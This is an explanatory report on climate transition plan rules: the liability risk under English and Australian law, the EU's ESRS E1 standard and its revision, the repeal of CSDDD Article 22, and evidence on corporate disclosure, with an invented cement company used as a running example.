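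The barristers explain that, to win damages for a false statement under English law, a claimant generally has to show that it misrepresented a present or past fact. "We will emit 7 Mt in 2030" is a statement about the future, so missing the target does not by itself make the company liable. But a court may decide that the sentence also implies a present fact, that the board considers the target feasible and believes it has a reasonable basis for thinking so. If Tarrant's directors already knew that the government had abandoned the pipeline, that implied statement was false when they made it.

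For statements in a listed company's reports, the claimant must also overcome the defence of honest belief, and Erskine Chambers describes two further obstacles. Courts expect stronger evidence of dishonesty than of carelessness, and a director must have realised that he or she was making the implied statement. The directors at risk would be those who knew they had "plucked the target out of the air", or who approved it without considering whether it was feasible.

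Section 463 of the Companies Act gives directors additional protection. If a report covered by the section contains a false statement, investors cannot sue the directors for it. Only the company can, and it has to show that they were dishonest. If investors won damages from Tarrant, Tarrant could therefore try to recover the money from a dishonest director, but not from a careless one.

Carelessness matters more when a company uses its plan for other purposes. If Tarrant cites its emissions forecast while negotiating the sale of a cement works, the buyer may have a claim unless Tarrant can prove that it had reasonable grounds for believing the forecast. When the barristers wrote, a similar test applied to prospectuses, the documents companies use to offer shares to the public. Rules in force since January 2026 apply the more lenient recklessness test to certain forward-looking statements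 in a prospectus, if the company labels them as such.

The opinion concludes that a duty to disclose plans would not materially increase the liability risk for companies or directors, and that they need no new legal protection. This seems right for honest companies, though it depends partly on section 463 covering transition plans. The barristers assumed that it would, but days later the government published a consultation in which it asked whether it should. The barristers also acknowledged that courts have barely examined the section, and that it may not protect information that a company includes in a report voluntarily, which could include a transition plan that no law requires.

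A company that is sued also has to pay lawyers, even if it wins. The barristers thought that claimants would be very unlikely to bring a rational claim of dishonesty against directors who had been reasonably careful. ClientEarth, which wants stricter rules, accepts that claims may rise once companies have to disclose more. It argues that the extra claims would expose bad practice and that the legal test for any given statement would stay the same. That may not reassure finance directors, who would still face the legal costs. However, the investor cases that ClientEarth cites concern problems such as overstated profits, bribery and labour violations, and none concerns an honest climate forecast that proved wrong.

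Comply or explain would not clearly help companies worried about liability. ClientEarth's *Supplemental Opinion on Potential Liability for Climate-Related Transition Plan Disclosures* (2026) compares publishing a plan with explaining why there is none, and finds neither clearly riskier overall. An explanation is likely to contain more statements of fact, which are easier to prove false. Suppose Osgood says it has no plan because it lacks certain data, when it actually has the data. That would be false, but few investors would have bought shares because of it, so few could show that it had cost them money.

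The everyday burden of producing a plan is a better objection than the fear of lawsuits. TLT's *Climate transition plans legal opinion on disclosure liabilities for directors and companies*, a law firm's summary of the first opinion, mentions the extra work of gathering and verifying the information. The barristers accepted that there would be extra work but left policymakers to decide whether it was proportionate.

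### Can a plan lower legal risk?

ClientEarth argues that a plan can lower a company's legal risk. It points out that companies already face legal claims over greenwashing, their contribution to climate damage and their directors' handling of climate risk. The charity cites a count of more than 2,600 climate cases, 70% of them filed since 2015.

The argument is strongest for disclosures that the law already requires. In January 2025 the FRC found that the quality of climate reporting by large private companies and those on London's junior market varied widely, and that some had left out required information. Erskine Chambers thinks that preparing a detailed plan would help companies comply. It would also make recklessness less likely, because an unrealistic target is hard to sustain once somebody has to write down the steps, costs and assumptions. If Tarrant's directors have read a page on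 the pipeline, it is harder to accuse them of failing to consider it.

The argument is weaker on directors' duties. In 2023 the High Court dismissed ClientEarth's own claim that Shell's directors had mismanaged climate risk. If such claims rarely succeed, a plan that protects directors against them is worth less. The count of 2,600 cases also overstates the danger to companies, because most climate cases are against governments. And a plan protects a company only if the company follows it or openly reports departing from it. If the company ignores the plan, critics can use it as evidence against the company.

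### Australia's temporary limits on who may sue

Australian companies had more reason to worry. Under Australian law, a statement about the future counts as misleading if the company had no reasonable grounds for making it, and a claimant does not have to prove dishonesty. A director who sincerely but unreasonably believed in the pipeline could therefore lose a case in Australia even if the same belief would be a defence in the UK.

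When Australia made climate reports compulsory, it temporarily limited who could sue over them. For financial years beginning in 2025 to 2027, private claimants cannot sue over statements about transition plans, Scope 3 emissions or scenario analysis that a company makes in its sustainability report to comply with the standard. For financial years beginning in 2025, the protection also covers other forward-looking climate statements in the report. The securities regulator can still sue, and prosecutors can still bring criminal charges. The protection does not apply when a company voluntarily repeats such a statement elsewhere, for example in a presentation to investors.

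ClientEarth opposes such "holidays" from liability, arguing that they leave investors uncompensated for reckless statements and encourage companies to publish a lot of poor information behind disclaimers. The case against them is strong in England, where honest directors already have a defence. A temporary limit is easier to justify in Australia, because companies are making difficult estimates for the first time under a stricter test, and the regulator can still act against the worst of them. California's SB 53 permanently exempts good-faith statements, whereas Australia's protection for transition plans will not cover financial years that begin after 2027.

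## ESRS E1: a reporting standard with a 1.5°C reference point

Under IFRS S2, a company with no transition plan can leave the subject out of its report, and a company with a weak plan does not have to measure it against 1.5°C. ESRS E1, the EU's climate standard, requires more on both points. It is one of the European Sustainability Reporting Standards, which the European Commission adopted in July 2023. The Commission takes advice on the standards from EFRAG, a non-profit association. The standards are an annex to an EU regulation, so they are already law, and the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive determines which companies must use them.

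### The ten items in the 2023 text

Disclosure requirement E1-1 tells a company to disclose its transition plan "for climate change mitigation", which means cutting emissions rather than preparing for floods and heat. EFRAG's *ESRS E1* (2023) lists what the disclosure must contain. Suppose Tarrant Cement, which plans to cut its emissions from 10 Mt to 7 Mt by 2030, is based in the EU. It would have to explain how this target is compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C. It would also have to describe its "decarbonisation levers" (types of measure, here new materials, new fuels and carbon capture) and the main actions planned under each, and quantify the investment and funding that support them.

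Another item is locked-in emissions, which a company's existing or firmly planned assets and products will cause over their lifetimes. Suppose one of Tarrant's kilns emits 1 Mt a year and can run until 2055. It would emit 25 Mt from the start of 2026 to the end of 2050, and it would still be running five years after the EU is supposed to be climate neutral. Tarrant must therefore explain whether the kiln endangers its targets and what it plans to do about it. The 2023 text suggested adding up the tonnes in this way but required only a description in words.

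Tarrant then has to explain how the plan fits its business strategy and financial planning, state whether its governing bodies have approved the plan, and report progress. The approval disclosure is easy to make but useful, because a sustainability department can write a plan that the finance director has never budgeted for.

A company must also disclose significant investment in coal, oil and gas, and any plans to align its activities with the EU Taxonomy, the EU's list of environmentally sustainable activities. Finally, it must say whether EU rules exclude it from "Paris-aligned" stock indices, which leave out companies with too much fossil-fuel business.

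### How the comparison with 1.5°C works

To show whether a target is compatible with 1.5°C, the company calculates a reference value. It takes its emissions in a base year and applies the cut that a 1.5°C pathway requires by the target date:

reference value = base-year emissions × (1 − required cut)

Suppose that all of Tarrant's 10 Mt fall under Scopes 1 and 2, and that a pathway for the whole economy requires a 42% cut by 2030. The reference value is then 5.8 Mt, and Tarrant's target of 7 Mt misses it by 1.2 Mt. Now suppose that a pathway drawn up for cement requires only 25%. The reference value rises to 7.5 Mt, and the same target passes comfortably. (Both percentages are invented.)

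The 2023 text points companies to a sector pathway where one exists. It states that public policy has not defined one for every sector, and that an economy-wide pathway is limited because it simply applies a national goal to a company. This approach is a practical answer to the problem the British government left open in its consultation. However, it gives the company some choice of method, so the benchmark is only partly external. The main safeguard is that the company must disclose which method it used.

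Companies must also leave carbon credits out of their targets, so Tarrant could not use them to make up for a late pipeline.

A company can fail this comparison and still comply with the standard. The 2023 text made this awkward because E1-1 required companies to explain how their targets "are compatible" with 1.5°C, even when they were not. A separate paragraph required companies to state whether the targets were compatible. The application requirements resolved most of the difficulty by treating the explanation as disclosure of the target next to a benchmark. Tarrant could therefore publish 7 Mt beside 5.8 Mt and leave readers to judge the difference.

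EFRAG's revised *ESRS E1* (2026) is clearer. A company whose targets are not compatible with 1.5°C must say so, compare them with the reference values, and explain how it has considered future developments, such as changes in sales, regulation or technology. The European Commission made this change itself after receiving EFRAG's draft, according to the explanatory memorandum to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026).

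The change is stricter in one way, because Tarrant must now point out the missing 1.2 Mt itself instead of leaving readers to notice it. But it also confirms that a company may report a transition plan that falls short of 1.5°C, which the 2023 wording had left somewhat unclear. Neither version lets anyone reject the plan as inadequate.

### A company with no plan must say so

Osgood Cement, Tarrant's rival, has neither a target nor a plan. Under the 2023 text, it must say whether it will adopt a plan and, if so, when. It could meet this requirement by writing "We have no transition plan and do not intend to adopt one".

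The rule is weaker than comply or explain in one respect, since Osgood does not have to give a reason for having no plan. It still improves on IFRS S2, because investors and campaigners can count the companies that admit to having no plan, and a board may be uncomfortable approving that admission every year. If Osgood promises a plan by 2028, readers can look for it in that year's report.

The revised rule is less strict about the date, since a company now indicates when it "expects" to adopt a plan, but stricter about what counts as one. A plan must have certain key features, including targets, actions, funding and approval by the company's governing bodies. A company whose plan lacks any of them must disclose that it has no plan. This applies to a company with only a target, which could pass as a plan under IFRS S2, though the company must still disclose the target.

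All this applies only if climate change is a material topic for the company, as it surely is for a cement maker. Neither version requires Osgood to adopt a plan. The EU put that duty in a separate directive, then deleted it in February 2026.

### Effects on the company and effects by the company

IFRS S2 covers how climate change may affect a company's finances. ESRS E1 covers both that and the company's own effect on the climate. Under ESRS E1, a matter is material if it is important in either respect, a test known as double materiality.

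If Tarrant paid nothing for its emissions, it might call the extra million tonnes from a late pipeline immaterial under IFRS S2. It could not do so under ESRS E1, because a million tonnes of carbon dioxide has a substantial effect on the climate regardless of who pays for it.

Double materiality also covers the people the plan affects. If Tarrant closes an old works to meet its target, it reports the effects on employees under the EU's standard on a company's own workforce, and the effects on the nearby town under the standard on affected communities. It reports dust from a quarry under the standard on pollution. Trade unions and local councils would read these disclosures even if an investor might skip them.

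EY's *European Commission adopts revised ESRS for sustainability reporting* notes that the revised standards keep double materiality, but they apply it more sparingly. EFRAG's draft said that a company "is not required to" report immaterial information. The Commission changed this to "shall not", with defined exceptions. The change should make reports shorter, but it may also give a cautious company a reason to leave out a borderline item it would previously have included to be safe.

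Companies can now also withhold more information. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), known as Omnibus I, allows them to omit trade secrets, classified information, and information that would seriously prejudice their commercial position. The last exemption looks broader than the one in the international standards, which covers opportunities but not risks. Conditions are meant to keep such omissions exceptional. Tarrant could hardly use the exemption to hide its dependence on a public pipeline, but it might withhold the price it has negotiated for using the pipeline.

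### What the revision did to E1-1

EFRAG's draft cut the number of mandatory datapoints across all the standards by 61%. The drafters left the requirement on transition plans largely intact, mainly by merging items instead of deleting them.

| Item in 2023 | In the revised E1-1 |
|---|---|
| Compatibility of targets with 1.5°C | Kept, with a duty to explain targets that are not compatible |
| Decarbonisation levers and key actions | Merged into a description of the plan's key features |
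| Investment and funding | Merged; can be limited to approved and announced actions and their planned funding |
| Link to strategy and financial planning | Merged; no mention of financial planning |
| Approval by governing bodies | Merged |
| Locked-in emissions | Kept, without the separate explanation of plans for high-emission assets |
| Investment in coal, oil and gas | Kept |
| Progress | Kept, with more detail on what to report |
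| Plans to align with the EU Taxonomy | Dropped |
| Exclusion from Paris-aligned indices | Dropped |
| Key assumptions and dependencies | New |

The new item matters most for Tarrant. The 2023 version of E1-1 did not list assumptions or dependencies, although other paragraphs required a company to discuss future developments and its access to finance. A reader might or might not have learned about the pipeline from those paragraphs. The revised text requires a company to disclose the dependencies its plan relies on, and gives the deployment of technologies as an example. IFRS S2 already had a similar requirement, and one aim of the revision was to bring the two sets of standards closer.

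The limit on funding information works against this. Tarrant's capture plant, which makes up three-quarters of the plan's cost, is still unfunded. If the board has not yet approved the plant, Tarrant can apparently leave that cost out of its funding figures. It would still have to disclose that the plan depends on money it does not have, so readers would know about the gap but perhaps not its size.

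Companies also have no finished EU guidance on how to write these disclosures. EFRAG last discussed its *Draft Implementation Guidance Transition Plan for Climate Change Mitigation* (2025) in February 2025. It never approved the draft, but it put the work on hold until it could base the guidance on the simplified standards.

The savings will probably be smaller than the cut in datapoints suggests, because a company that drops a datapoint from its report may still need most of the data behind it. Using its own draft rather than the Commission's final text, EFRAG estimated that companies still covered by the rules would save an average of 34% of their reporting costs over five years. Forvis Mazars' *Navigating the revised ESRS*, a guide from an accounting firm that sells help with these reports, also expects the burden to fall by less than the number of datapoints.

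### Which version applies, and to whom

The Commission adopted the revised standards on 3 July 2026, and the EU published them in its Official Journal on 21 September. They entered into force on 10 November and become compulsory for financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2027, according to XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law*. So the first compulsory reports will come out in 2028.

For the 2026 financial year, companies required to report can choose among the existing standards, the existing standards with some of the new reliefs, and the revised standards. They must state which they chose. Two cement makers reporting in 2027 could therefore follow different versions of E1-1, and only one would have to list the dependencies of its plan.

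Far fewer companies will have to make that choice. The reporting directive originally covered large companies and most smaller listed ones. Omnibus I limits the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees on average and more than €450 million in turnover. Non-EU companies are covered if their EU turnover exceeds €450 million, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*. The same summary describes an exemption in 2025 and 2026 for companies that had to start reporting for 2024 but are now out of scope.

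Parliament and the Council argued that the companies still covered have the greatest effects on society and the environment and can best afford to report. This is plausible on average, but neither threshold is based on emissions. A highly automated cement maker with 800 employees, €600 million in turnover and emissions of 4 Mt a year would be exempt, while a consultancy with 5,000 employees and the same turnover would be covered, even though its emissions might be tiny.

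Omnibus I also limits what the remaining companies can require from smaller suppliers. Suppliers with no more than 1,000 employees may refuse to give a reporting company more information than a simpler voluntary standard contains, and the company can use estimates instead. For Tarrant, this mainly affects Scope 3 data, such as its hauliers' emissions, which was already poor.

### What an assurance provider can say about a plan

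Companies in scope must still get limited assurance on their sustainability reports. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the provider gives an opinion that the report meets the criteria. In a limited one, it does less work and states only whether it has found anything to suggest that the report does not meet them. The Commission was due to adopt standards for reasonable assurance by October 2028 if a study found them feasible. Omnibus I removed that requirement to avoid raising companies' costs.

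The EU has not finished its standard for limited assurance either. Omnibus I moved the deadline from October 2026 to July 2027, and the Commission opened a consultation on a draft in November 2026 (The Brussels Times, *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards*, 2026). In the meantime, providers can use guidelines from the committee of EU audit regulators, but these are not a standard, and each member state decides whether to recommend or require them (Linklaters, *Sustainability assurance*). Spanish authorities recommended taking them into account alongside ISSA 5000, a global standard that, according to IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025), covers both levels of assurance. How closely a provider examines a plan may therefore depend on the country.

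A provider can check much of Tarrant's disclosure. It can read the board minutes to see whether the directors approved the plan, check the accounts to see how much Tarrant has spent, and recalculate the reference value. If that value is 5.8 Mt and Tarrant describes its target of 7 Mt as compatible with 1.5°C, the provider should object. If Tarrant admits that the target is not compatible and explains why, the provider can issue a clean conclusion, because the report is accurate even though the plan is inadequate. Osgood, which has no plan, can also get a clean conclusion by saying so.

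The provider cannot vouch for the forecast. It can ask managers why they expect the pipeline to open by 2029 and read their correspondence with the government, but it would not normally commission its own engineering study. Reasonable assurance would require more evidence for such assumptions. The EU's decision to drop reasonable assurance probably matters less for forecasts than for the reported figures on last year's emissions, where more checking would find more mistakes.

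## The EU due-diligence directive: a duty to carry out a plan, enacted and repealed

Under ESRS E1, Osgood Cement can report every year that it has no transition plan and does not intend to adopt one. A second EU law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, would have removed that option. The directive, in force since July 2024, mainly requires large companies to find and address human rights abuses and environmental damage in their own operations and supply chains. Its Article 22 combined the three strongest kinds of rule by requiring companies to adopt a climate transition plan, carry it out, and aim it at an external benchmark. The EU deleted the article in February 2026, before any company had to comply with it.

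### The text, clause by clause

A directive binds companies through the national laws that member states pass to implement it. Article 22 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024) told member states to ensure that companies "adopt and put into effect" a transition plan. *The CS3D's obligation on climate change*, a commentary by the law firm Baker McKenzie that uses the numbering of an earlier draft, treats adopting the plan and putting it into effect as separate obligations. Article 22 covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in worldwide turnover, and foreign companies with more than €450 million in EU turnover.

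The plan had to aim, "through best efforts", to make the company's business model and strategy compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C and with the EU's own climate targets, including climate neutrality by 2050. The article also listed what the plan must contain:

- Targets for 2030 and for every fifth year up to 2050, based on "conclusive scientific evidence". Where appropriate, these had to include absolute cuts in Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions. Tarrant Cement, whose plan stops at 7 Mt in 2030, would have needed four more targets.
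- The decarbonisation levers and key actions for reaching those targets, such as new products or technologies.
- An explanation of the investment and funding behind the plan, with figures.
- The role of the company's management and supervisory bodies.

Most of this overlaps with the disclosures in ESRS E1. The company also had to update the plan every 12 months and describe its progress towards the targets.

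To spare companies from writing two plans, Article 22 treated any company that reported a plan under the reporting directive as having met the duty to adopt one. A subsidiary could rely on its parent's reported plan in the same way. Neither rule removed the duty to carry out the plan. Tarrant, which already reports a plan, might have had little new to write but would have had to carry it out. Osgood would have had to write a plan from scratch.

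The shortcut could have undermined the 1.5°C benchmark, because ESRS E1 lets a company report a plan that falls short of 1.5°C as long as it says so. Read literally, Article 22 would have let Tarrant meet its duty to adopt a plan by publishing one that was too weak, and then carry that plan out. But the directive also required supervisors to check a plan's design against the article's requirements, which suggests that reporting a weak plan would not have been enough.

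### What "best efforts" would have meant in a dispute

The article itself applied "best efforts" to the plan's pursuit of compatibility with 1.5°C. A recital (one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law) extended this to the company's own targets. The recital described the duty as an "obligation of means and not of results", as quoted by Baker McKenzie, so the company had to try, but missing a target was not in itself a breach. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a negotiating text from the later repeal, restates the rest of the recital: companies should strive to reach their targets, but specific circumstances may make this no longer reasonable.

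Suppose Tarrant emits 8 Mt in 2030 instead of 7 Mt because the government has not built the pipeline for its captured carbon dioxide. Tarrant can show that it designed the capture plant, applied for permits and offered to share the pipeline with a refinery, so it has probably made its best efforts. Now suppose the pipeline opens on time, but Tarrant cancels its switch to cleaner kiln fuel because the old fuel has become cheaper. Tarrant made that decision itself, and wanting higher profits would be a poor defence.

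A jump in the price of the cleaner fuel would be harder to judge. Tarrant could still switch, but it might lose money on every tonne of cement. The directive did not specify how large a loss would make carrying out the plan unreasonable. A supervisor might have compared Tarrant with other cement makers, but if none of them had switched either, none would have been at fault by that standard.

The benchmark was also open to dispute because, as under ESRS E1, the result depended on which emissions pathway a company used. The Commission was due to issue practical guidance on plans by July 2027 and was developing emissions pathways for individual sectors. The guidance and pathways would probably have narrowed the dispute but not ended it.

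### What supervisors could examine

Each member state had to appoint an authority to supervise compliance with Article 22, but the directive then described the authority's task more narrowly, as supervising the "adoption and design" of the plan. The authority could plainly have objected to a plan with no target for 2040. It is less clear whether it could have penalised a company for failing to carry out a well-designed plan.

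Tarrant's lawyers would have pointed to the words "adoption and design". A campaign group would have answered that other provisions let the authority investigate and penalise breaches of any national rule adopted under the directive, including the rule on carrying out plans. The campaigners' reading fits the directive as a whole better, but companies could still have litigated the question.

Under the directive, anyone with objective reasons to think that a company was breaking the rules could submit a "substantiated concern" to the authority, which had to assess it and explain its conclusion. A complainant with a legitimate interest could then ask a court or similar body to review what the authority had done or failed to do. Under a disclosure law, by contrast, it is mostly investors who can sue, and only over false or misleading statements.

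An authority that found a breach had to give the company time to fix it, where possible, but could still impose a fine. Member states had to set the maximum fine at no less than 5% of the company's worldwide turnover. If Tarrant had a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine would have been at least €100 million. The fine itself would have depended on how serious the breach was, how much money Tarrant had saved by it, and what Tarrant had done to remedy it.

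The directive's compensation rules did not cover Article 22. They applied to companies that failed to prevent or end specific harms to people or the environment. A farmer with flooded fields could not have used them to sue Tarrant for neglecting its climate plan, although national law might have allowed such a suit.

### From softening to deletion in one year

On 26 February 2025, seven months after the directive entered into force, the Commission proposed the package that became Omnibus I. The proposal kept Article 22 and its requirement to adopt a plan, but deleted the words "put into effect" and required the plan only to outline "implementing actions". The Commission said it wanted to match the wording of the reporting directive, but the change would in substance have removed the duty to implement the plan.

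In April the EU postponed the directive's first application date by a year, to July 2028. Meanwhile, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, was divided over Article 22. Several delegations wanted to keep its obligations and several others wanted to delete the article, according to the Council's draft mandate of 21 June. The compromise kept a duty to adopt a plan but weakened nearly all the related provisions.

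| | Directive of 2024 | Commission, February 2025 | Council draft, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a plan | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional for two years, then compulsory |
| Putting it into effect | Compulsory | Dropped | Dropped |
| Standard of effort | Best efforts | Best efforts | Reasonable efforts |
| Aim for the business | Compatible with 1.5°C | Compatible with 1.5°C | Contributes to limiting warming in line with the Paris Agreement |
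| Listed contents | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional |

The draft defined reasonable efforts as the steps a diligent person would take to achieve the plan's targets, considering industry best practice, the effectiveness of the actions and proportionality. Under the draft, a company would not have had to make every possible effort, which would have helped with the question of Tarrant's fuel. The draft also raised the size thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and postponed the directive again, to July 2029. With the two optional years, no company would have had to adopt a plan before July 2031.

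Pressure also came from outside the EU. In a joint statement with the United States on 21 August 2025, the EU committed to proposing changes to "climate-transition-related obligations" (reproduced in a briefing by the Japanese stock exchange group, JPX, 2025). In October the American energy secretary and the Qatari energy minister wrote to the EU about its corporate climate rules.

Parliament's majority went further than the Council's compromise, and the EU deleted Article 22 in full. ClientEarth's *Sustainability Due Diligence after the Omnibus* (2026) attributes the deletion to a majority of right-wing and far-right parties in Parliament, after heavy lobbying by the fossil fuel industry. ClientEarth campaigned against the deletion, so this is an opponent's account of the politics.

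Negotiations between the institutions took about a month, according to *Omnibus I Package* (2026), a summary by the law firm Eubelius. Preferred by Nature (2025), a non-profit that works on sustainable land use and supply chains, compared the old text with the December deal and listed transition plans as "Requirement eliminated". Parliament approved the deal on 16 December 2025 and the Council on 24 February 2026. The EU published it two days later, exactly a year after the Commission's proposal, and it took effect on 18 March, the date HSF Kramer had given in its *Omnibus I update* (2026).

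### Why the legislators deleted it

In a two-sentence official explanation, the European Parliament and Council said the provisions had been "deemed to be disproportionate", mainly because of the administrative burden on companies and supervisors, and could lead to legal uncertainty. They added that deleting the provisions would allow a more targeted implementation of the rest of the directive.

The argument about burden is stronger for some companies than for others. EU companies large enough for the narrowed directive are also large enough for the reporting directive, so they already have to report either a plan or the lack of one. Tarrant would have had only modest extra paperwork, but Osgood would have had to pay for a plan it did not want. Supervisors would also have had the difficult job of judging plans from the roughly 1,000 corporate groups that ClientEarth estimates the narrowed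 directive covers.

But the largest cost of an implementation duty is new kilns and fuels, which is not an administrative cost. The official reasons do not include this cost. They also do not explain why the Council's version, with its optional contents and less strict standard, would still have been too burdensome.

The complaint about legal uncertainty was stronger. The Council acknowledged in its draft that companies find it difficult to translate the goals of the Paris Agreement into specific steps for their own business. A company facing a fine of up to 5% of turnover could fairly ask for a clearer test than "compatible" and "best efforts". But that was a reason to improve the test rather than repeal the duty, and sector pathways were already being developed.

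Nobody appears to have weighed the costs and benefits properly before the law changed. The European Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission prepared the package. According to ClientEarth, the package lacked a proper impact assessment, meaningful consultation and a required check against the EU's climate law. The Ombudsman's finding does not show that deleting the duty to adopt a plan was wrong, because it concerned the Commission's proposal, which would have kept that duty.

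### The case for keeping it

A group of legal scholars opposed the proposal to remove the words "put into effect". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU legal academics express concern about the weakening of Article 22 CSDDD* reproduces their four objections: states would fail in their duty to regulate corporate emissions, national rules would diverge and litigation would increase, companies that disclosed plans but did not follow them might face more liability, and the transition would become more disorderly and expensive.

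The first objection also appears in a separate letter, the *Letter from legal scholars on Art. 22 CSDDD* (November 2025), which cites a 2024 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights held that states must have a regulatory framework capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. ClientEarth's *The Omnibus I Negotiations in light of the ICJ Advisory Opinion* (2025) uses the International Court of Justice's July 2025 opinion to argue that removing Article 22, or weakening it at all, would put the EU and its members in breach of their obligations.

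That conclusion goes too far. A duty to regulate emissions leaves governments some choice of method, and the EU can answer that it already charges cement makers for their emissions through its carbon market. The objection would be stronger if its supporters could show that the rules left without Article 22 are too weak, but that would require evidence about the whole of EU climate policy.

Opponents of the repeal also argued that it increased legal uncertainty rather than reducing it. ClientEarth said companies now face a patchwork of sector rules, disclosure duties and court decisions. It cited a Dutch appeal court's finding in 2024 that Shell has a duty of care to reduce its emissions, and a Paris court's ruling in October 2025 that TotalEnergies had misled consumers with its claims about carbon neutrality.

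Article 22 might have given courts across the EU a shared standard, but it would not have replaced national law, and Shell and TotalEnergies could have faced the same claims with it in force. The Dutch court declined to order Shell to cut emissions by a specific percentage, which shows how hard it is for judges to set a benchmark when none exists.

The scholars' warning about disclosure without follow-through applies mainly to companies that never meant to follow their plans. An honest company that changes course and reports the change faces much less legal risk, at least under English law. Still, after the repeal, a company can publish an ambitious plan and fail to carry it out without breaking any rule, as long as its reports are accurate. Article 22 was the only one of the four climate instruments designed to prevent this.

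### What is left

Companies covered by the reporting directive must still disclose a plan, or the lack of one, under ESRS E1. The rest of the due-diligence directive remains but applies to far fewer companies, with maximum fines of 3% of turnover. The repeal removed the planned guidance on transition plans and the Commission's duty to review the climate rules by 2030, so the EU has no scheduled date to reconsider the repeal.

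ClientEarth argues that some climate duty survives, because the directive still requires companies to address environmental damage from "harmful emissions", which could include greenhouse gases. This is possible but doubtful. The directive requires measurable damage with specified consequences, such as harm to a person's health, and it would be difficult to trace such harm to one company's carbon dioxide. Parliament had also proposed including climate change in the general due-diligence rules during negotiations on the original directive, according to *Protecting the Climate through EU Supply Chain Legislation*. The legislators instead chose a separate article on transition plans, which they have now deleted.

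A member state could still pass its own version of Article 22, since the amended directive does not restrict national climate laws that fall outside general due diligence. But it would have no experience with the original to draw on. The EU repealed the article more than two years before it would first have applied, so no authority examined a plan under it, no company paid a fine, and no court decided what best efforts required. The repeal is evidence that the duty was politically hard to sustain, but it does not show whether companies would have cut emissions faster or simply promised less. The closest test of such a duty may now come from California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to follow their own published frameworks.

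## What is known about the effects of climate plan disclosure

No company ever had to comply with Article 22, so the evidence on climate plans comes from weaker rules, under which companies report on a plan but need not carry it out. Such rules might lead more companies to publish plans, make the plans more specific and credible, or reduce emissions. Researchers have good figures on how many companies publish plans, but less complete figures on what the plans contain. The best evidence on emissions comes from older laws that made companies report their past emissions, whether or not they had a plan.

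### How many companies publish a plan

The largest count, EFRAG's *State of Play 2026* (2026), covers 905 sustainability statements for the 2025 financial year, all written under the EU's standards and checked by an assurance provider. Of these companies, 69% said they had a transition plan, up from 55% of 656 companies a year earlier. The two samples differ, but the share also rose by 14 percentage points among the 554 companies in both.

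EFRAG used a generative AI system to read the statements, then checked its answers by hand for 5% of the statements, or about 45. It accepted the answers to a question if it found fewer than three major errors and fewer than five minor ones. The 69% figure could therefore be off by a few points, but errors of that size are unlikely to explain the whole rise. The sample excludes companies that published after 20 April 2026 or did not publish in English. The share of companies with a plan was highest in Spain (89%) and France (85%), and among real estate companies (95%).

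The figures do not show why the share rose. The standard was the same in both years and never required a plan. Some boards may have disliked admitting that they had none, and some companies may have finished plans they promised a year earlier. Others may have started calling an existing strategy a plan. The study also includes voluntary reporting. Reporting under the standards was mandatory in 22 countries of the European Economic Area for 2025, and many companies elsewhere reported voluntarily (EY, 2026).

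The share of companies reporting a plan may soon become harder to interpret. The revised ESRS E1 defines a plan more strictly, so the share could fall in the reports due in 2028 even if no company has abandoned its plan.

The definition of a plan may also explain why other surveys have less encouraging results. BusinessGreen's *'Decarbonisation activity is widespread'* (November 2026) reported on an EY survey in which most companies were taking steps to cut emissions, but only a small group of leading companies had transition plans.

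Governments' policies are even harder to count than companies' plans. *Who is Planning for Net Zero?*, an Oxford working paper by Gupta, Lecavalier and colleagues (2026), identified 214 transition-planning policies in 36 of the 37 jurisdictions it examined. Of these, 142 policies in 33 jurisdictions were aimed at companies. The definition covers policies that only recommend planning as well as mandates, and the list includes an Egyptian scheme to promote green projects. The paper calls Article 22 "arguably the only regulation globally requiring corporate transition planning".

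Some of the less binding policies may still affect what companies do. Canada's Net Zero Challenge is voluntary, but companies that want federal contracts worth more than $25 million must take part, and participants must follow a technical guide to writing a plan. Gupta and colleagues map policies like this one but do not measure whether the policies improve plans or cut emissions.

Their paper also covers governments' own plans, which matter to any company that depends on public infrastructure. Tarrant Cement, the invented company that needs a pipeline for its captured carbon dioxide, would benefit from a government plan that gives the pipeline's opening date. In the Oxford data, 62 policies in 23 jurisdictions cover companies, whole sectors and governments together. A shared policy does not guarantee that the plans will be consistent with each other. Separate plans can also fit together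 badly, as in research the paper cites from Denmark, where towns' energy plans were not detailed enough to line up with the national renewable energy target.

### What the plans leave out

Companies are much more likely to report their targets than the obstacles to reaching them. Frank Bold's *Research sheds light onto companies’ first year sustainability disclosures* reviewed the first reports of 100 large European companies under the EU's standards. It found that 54% outlined a transition plan, almost the same share as in EFRAG's first-year sample, and 73% reported targets for cutting emissions. But only 15 of 56 companies explained what might jeopardise their plans, such as carbon-intensive assets, changes in the market or new regulation. Tarrant's missing pipeline is an example of this kind of information.

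Frank Bold, a public-interest law organisation, campaigned against the EU's cuts to these rules and presents the results as proof that the rules work. It therefore has a reason to emphasise progress, so its findings about gaps are probably more reliable than its findings about progress.

The standard may be partly responsible for the gap, since E1-1 did not list dependencies until the revision. If many more companies disclose dependencies in 2028, this will be some evidence that adding a heading changes what companies write. But the 2023 version did list locked-in emissions from existing assets, and companies often left this information out too.

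*Europe's Sustainability Reporting Rules are Working* (Engel, 2025), an article on the same review, says that many plans also lacked detail on implementation timelines, interim targets and financial assumptions. Companies in Central and Eastern Europe generally had weaker plans than those in Western Europe. Frank Bold's *Progress in companies' sustainability reports* says that disclosures of planned investments and implementation challenges are increasingly common but still uneven.

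Financial disclosure is a weak point even where companies publish figures. Some companies use an internal carbon price, a notional charge on their own emissions meant to make cleaner investments look more attractive. *The good, the bad and the ugly*, an analysis by the Swiss business school IMD of reports from large energy and utility companies, found that disclosures about such prices often had no clear connection to investment decisions. If Tarrant reports an internal price of £100 a tonne but ignores it when choosing a new kiln, investors learn nothing from the price about what Tarrant will build.

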